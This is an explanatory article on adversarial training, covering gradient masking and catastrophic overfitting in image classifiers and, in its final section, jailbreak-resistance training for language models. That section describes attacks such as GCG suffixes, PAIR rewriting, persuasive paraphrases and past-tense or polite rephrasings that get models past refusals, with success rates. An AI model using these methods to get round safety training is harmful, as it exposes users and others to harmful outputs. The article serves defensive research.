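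The theorem's guarantee holds only at the worst perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a single weight θ. The network outputs max(θx, 0), the correct output is 0, and the loss is the square of the output. The clean input is x = 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. With θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and a gradient step would shrink θ. At x = 0, the loss and its gradients with respect to x and θ are all zero, so FGSM leaves the input where it is and training never changes θ.

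PGD does not reliably find the true maximum either. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so training on it improves robustness to an attacker confined to that region. This argument does not cover the rest of the allowed region. In the two-pixel example, improving robustness at the corner (1, 1) can reduce it at (1, −1).

### Why weak attacks often work

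The one-weight network also shows that an attack can fail often and still train a robust network, provided that its failures do no harm and it continues to succeed sometimes. If FGSM starts from a random point between −1 and 1, half of the starts are positive. A full step from any of these reaches x = 1 after clipping, and the update shrinks θ. Updates from the other half leave θ unchanged. Training takes about twice as long, but θ still approaches zero.

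FGSM is hardly a weak attack on image classifiers early in training. As long as the loss stays nearly linear around each image, FGSM and PGD find nearly the same perturbations, which would explain why single-step training performs almost as well as multi-step training at small radii.

Wong and colleagues' lesson that defenders can do without strong attacks therefore holds only while the weak attack remains nearly as effective against the network. For FGSM, this requires most of the important gradient signs to stay correct over the whole step. The network has this property at initialization but can lose it during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also cite an earlier proposal to start with FGSM and switch to multi-step attacks later, because its analysis suggested that the inner problem needs a more accurate solution towards the end of training.

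### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attacker to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish networks that learn to mask their gradients from defences whose design causes the masking. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by design, and trace it to operations without usable derivatives, randomness, and very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. In catastrophic overfitting, a network with no unusual components learns to mask its gradients.

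Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 networks show what it looks like at 8/255.

| Test images | Accuracy after FGSM training | Accuracy after PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, using the network's own gradients | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| FGSM, using an ordinary network's gradients | 53.7% | 85.6% |
| PGD-7, using the network's own gradients | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The PGD-trained network is most vulnerable to attacks that use its own gradients, as expected. Attacks that use the FGSM-trained network's own gradients make the images easier for it to classify, while attacks that use an unrelated network's gradients cause it to make many errors.

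A high failure rate for the training attack is therefore not evidence of robustness, because the attack fails both on a robust network and on one that resists only that attack. Accuracy under the attack that exceeds clean accuracy, as in the table, is reason to suspect catastrophic overfitting, but lower accuracy doesn't rule it out, because some collapsed networks don't show this reversal.

### A history of weak tests

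Researchers came to distrust weak attacks after using them to test defences. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At any radius above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can be that robust.

Defences can appear more robust than they are even when tested with multi-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed, without formal proof, to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to about 8/255, and cascade adversarial training kept 15% under perturbations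 of up to about 4/255.

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions with SPSA, which needs no gradients. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10. Another defence, a denoiser, had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. Ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 75% to 0% when the researchers attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network. A PGD-trained network was much more robust. Only 0.2% of the test images withstood PGD but not SPSA, which is decent evidence that PGD training had not just made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

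Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the network do more damage than attacks with it.
- Some images survive even when the attacker can change them without limit.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

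The first sign doesn't help identify a typical collapsed network, because PGD lowers its accuracy far more than FGSM does. The last sign is more useful, because it matches the erratic accuracy that Teymourian and colleagues measured in a collapsed network at different radii.

Testing has improved since 2018, and AutoAttack is now routine, but masking still misleads researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a recent image defence had a loss surface too jagged for ordinary gradient attacks to follow. Much of the jaggedness came from random changes the defence made to each image, and switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother. Two existing tests would have exposed the problem in the original evaluation.

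### Checking with a stronger attack

Anyone who trains with a weak attack should regularly test the current weights with a stronger attack that is not used in training. If the stronger attack is used in training, it becomes part of the training loss, and the network may learn to defeat it too.

Checking accuracy against PGD takes little compute on CIFAR-10. An epoch of FGSM training makes two passes over 50,000 images, or 100,000 image passes. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images adds 11,000, including the final classification, and gives a standard error of 1.6 points when accuracy is near 45%. Wong and colleagues' smaller check, PGD-5 on one minibatch, adds less than 1% to the epoch's image passes. With 128 images the standard error is 4.4 points, which is still small enough to detect a fall to zero.

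The check has several weaknesses:

- **Timing.** A collapse can take fewer than 100 batches, so a check after each epoch usually finds it too late to prevent it. The trainer needs a saved copy of the earlier weights.
- **Strength.** The network may also mask its gradients from the checking attack, as collapsed networks did with PGD-3 in Pan's runs and even with 50-step PGD in one of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments.
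- **Selection.** Keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 score favours networks that happen to fool PGD-10. The final test therefore needs an attack that played no part in training or selection, preferably of a different kind.

A check can prove that a network is vulnerable but not that it is robust. When researchers suspect masking, they usually have to design a stronger attack for that particular network, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes as slow and often far from obvious. Exact verification could determine whether the network is robust, but it works only for small networks.

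### Cheap attacks on language models

Adversarial training of language models also takes a lot of compute. It is usually meant to make a model refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them. GCG, a common attack, searches for a string of text to append to the request, and one search takes thousands of model evaluations.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with gradient steps on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. Their ten-step attack took 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for the GCG attack in R2D2, an earlier training method. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, so it was unclear whether robustness to them would help against written attacks.

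Training against embedding attacks with CAT made all the tested models more robust on average against three written attacks. However, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded against two of the models. In a control experiment with CAPO, a variant of CAT, the same fine-tuning without embedding attacks did not improve robustness.

CAPO also worked about as well with one attack step as with ten, though the one-step version reduced the model's general abilities slightly more. This is the closest parallel to single-step training on images, but it hardly tests for catastrophic overfitting, because the standard CAPO run makes only 360 weight updates, whereas FGSM training on CIFAR-10 typically collapsed after several thousand.

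Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. For a sample of four, the p-value of a correlation is exactly one minus its absolute value, so the correlation appears to come from just four models, all variants of one base model. That is too few to treat embedding attacks as a reliable substitute for GCG.

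*MixAT* (2025) tested models with a wider set of attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. On Llama3-8B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but 82.5% of requests still broke under at least one attack, compared with 90.0% for the original model. The table gives attack success rates for another model, Zephyr-7B, so lower is better. The PAP attack paraphrases the request persuasively.

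| Training on Zephyr-7B | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrased requests | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Embedding attacks on paraphrased requests (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Training on embedding attacks gave good protection against GCG but much less against rewriting, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. Training on both worked far better than training on either alone.

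CAT can fail without gradient masking. Its attack may find the worst perturbation near each training request and still miss a paraphrase, because the paraphrase's embeddings lie far from those of the original request. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model refused requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests phrased politely.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two sources of error. Catastrophic overfitting is a case of optimisation error, which arises when the attack misses the worst perturbation near a training example. A stronger attack can reduce this error. Approximation error arises when the training examples do not cover the inputs the model will receive, such as requests in the past tense or in another language, and reducing it requires more varied examples.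 Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 new prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective and applied embedding attacks to those. This made models considerably more robust than earlier methods had.

The analogy with images is weakest for checking the result. An image attack has a fixed allowed region, and a wrong label is easy to recognize. Language models have no agreed limit on how an attacker may rephrase a request, and a classifier or another model usually judges whether the answer is harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to the R2D2 version of Zephyr and 10% of requests to the CAT version. *MixAT* reports success rates of 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for what appears to be the same CAT model. Because PAIR results differ this much between papers, regular checks with PAIR could not reliably show whether low-compute training had worked.
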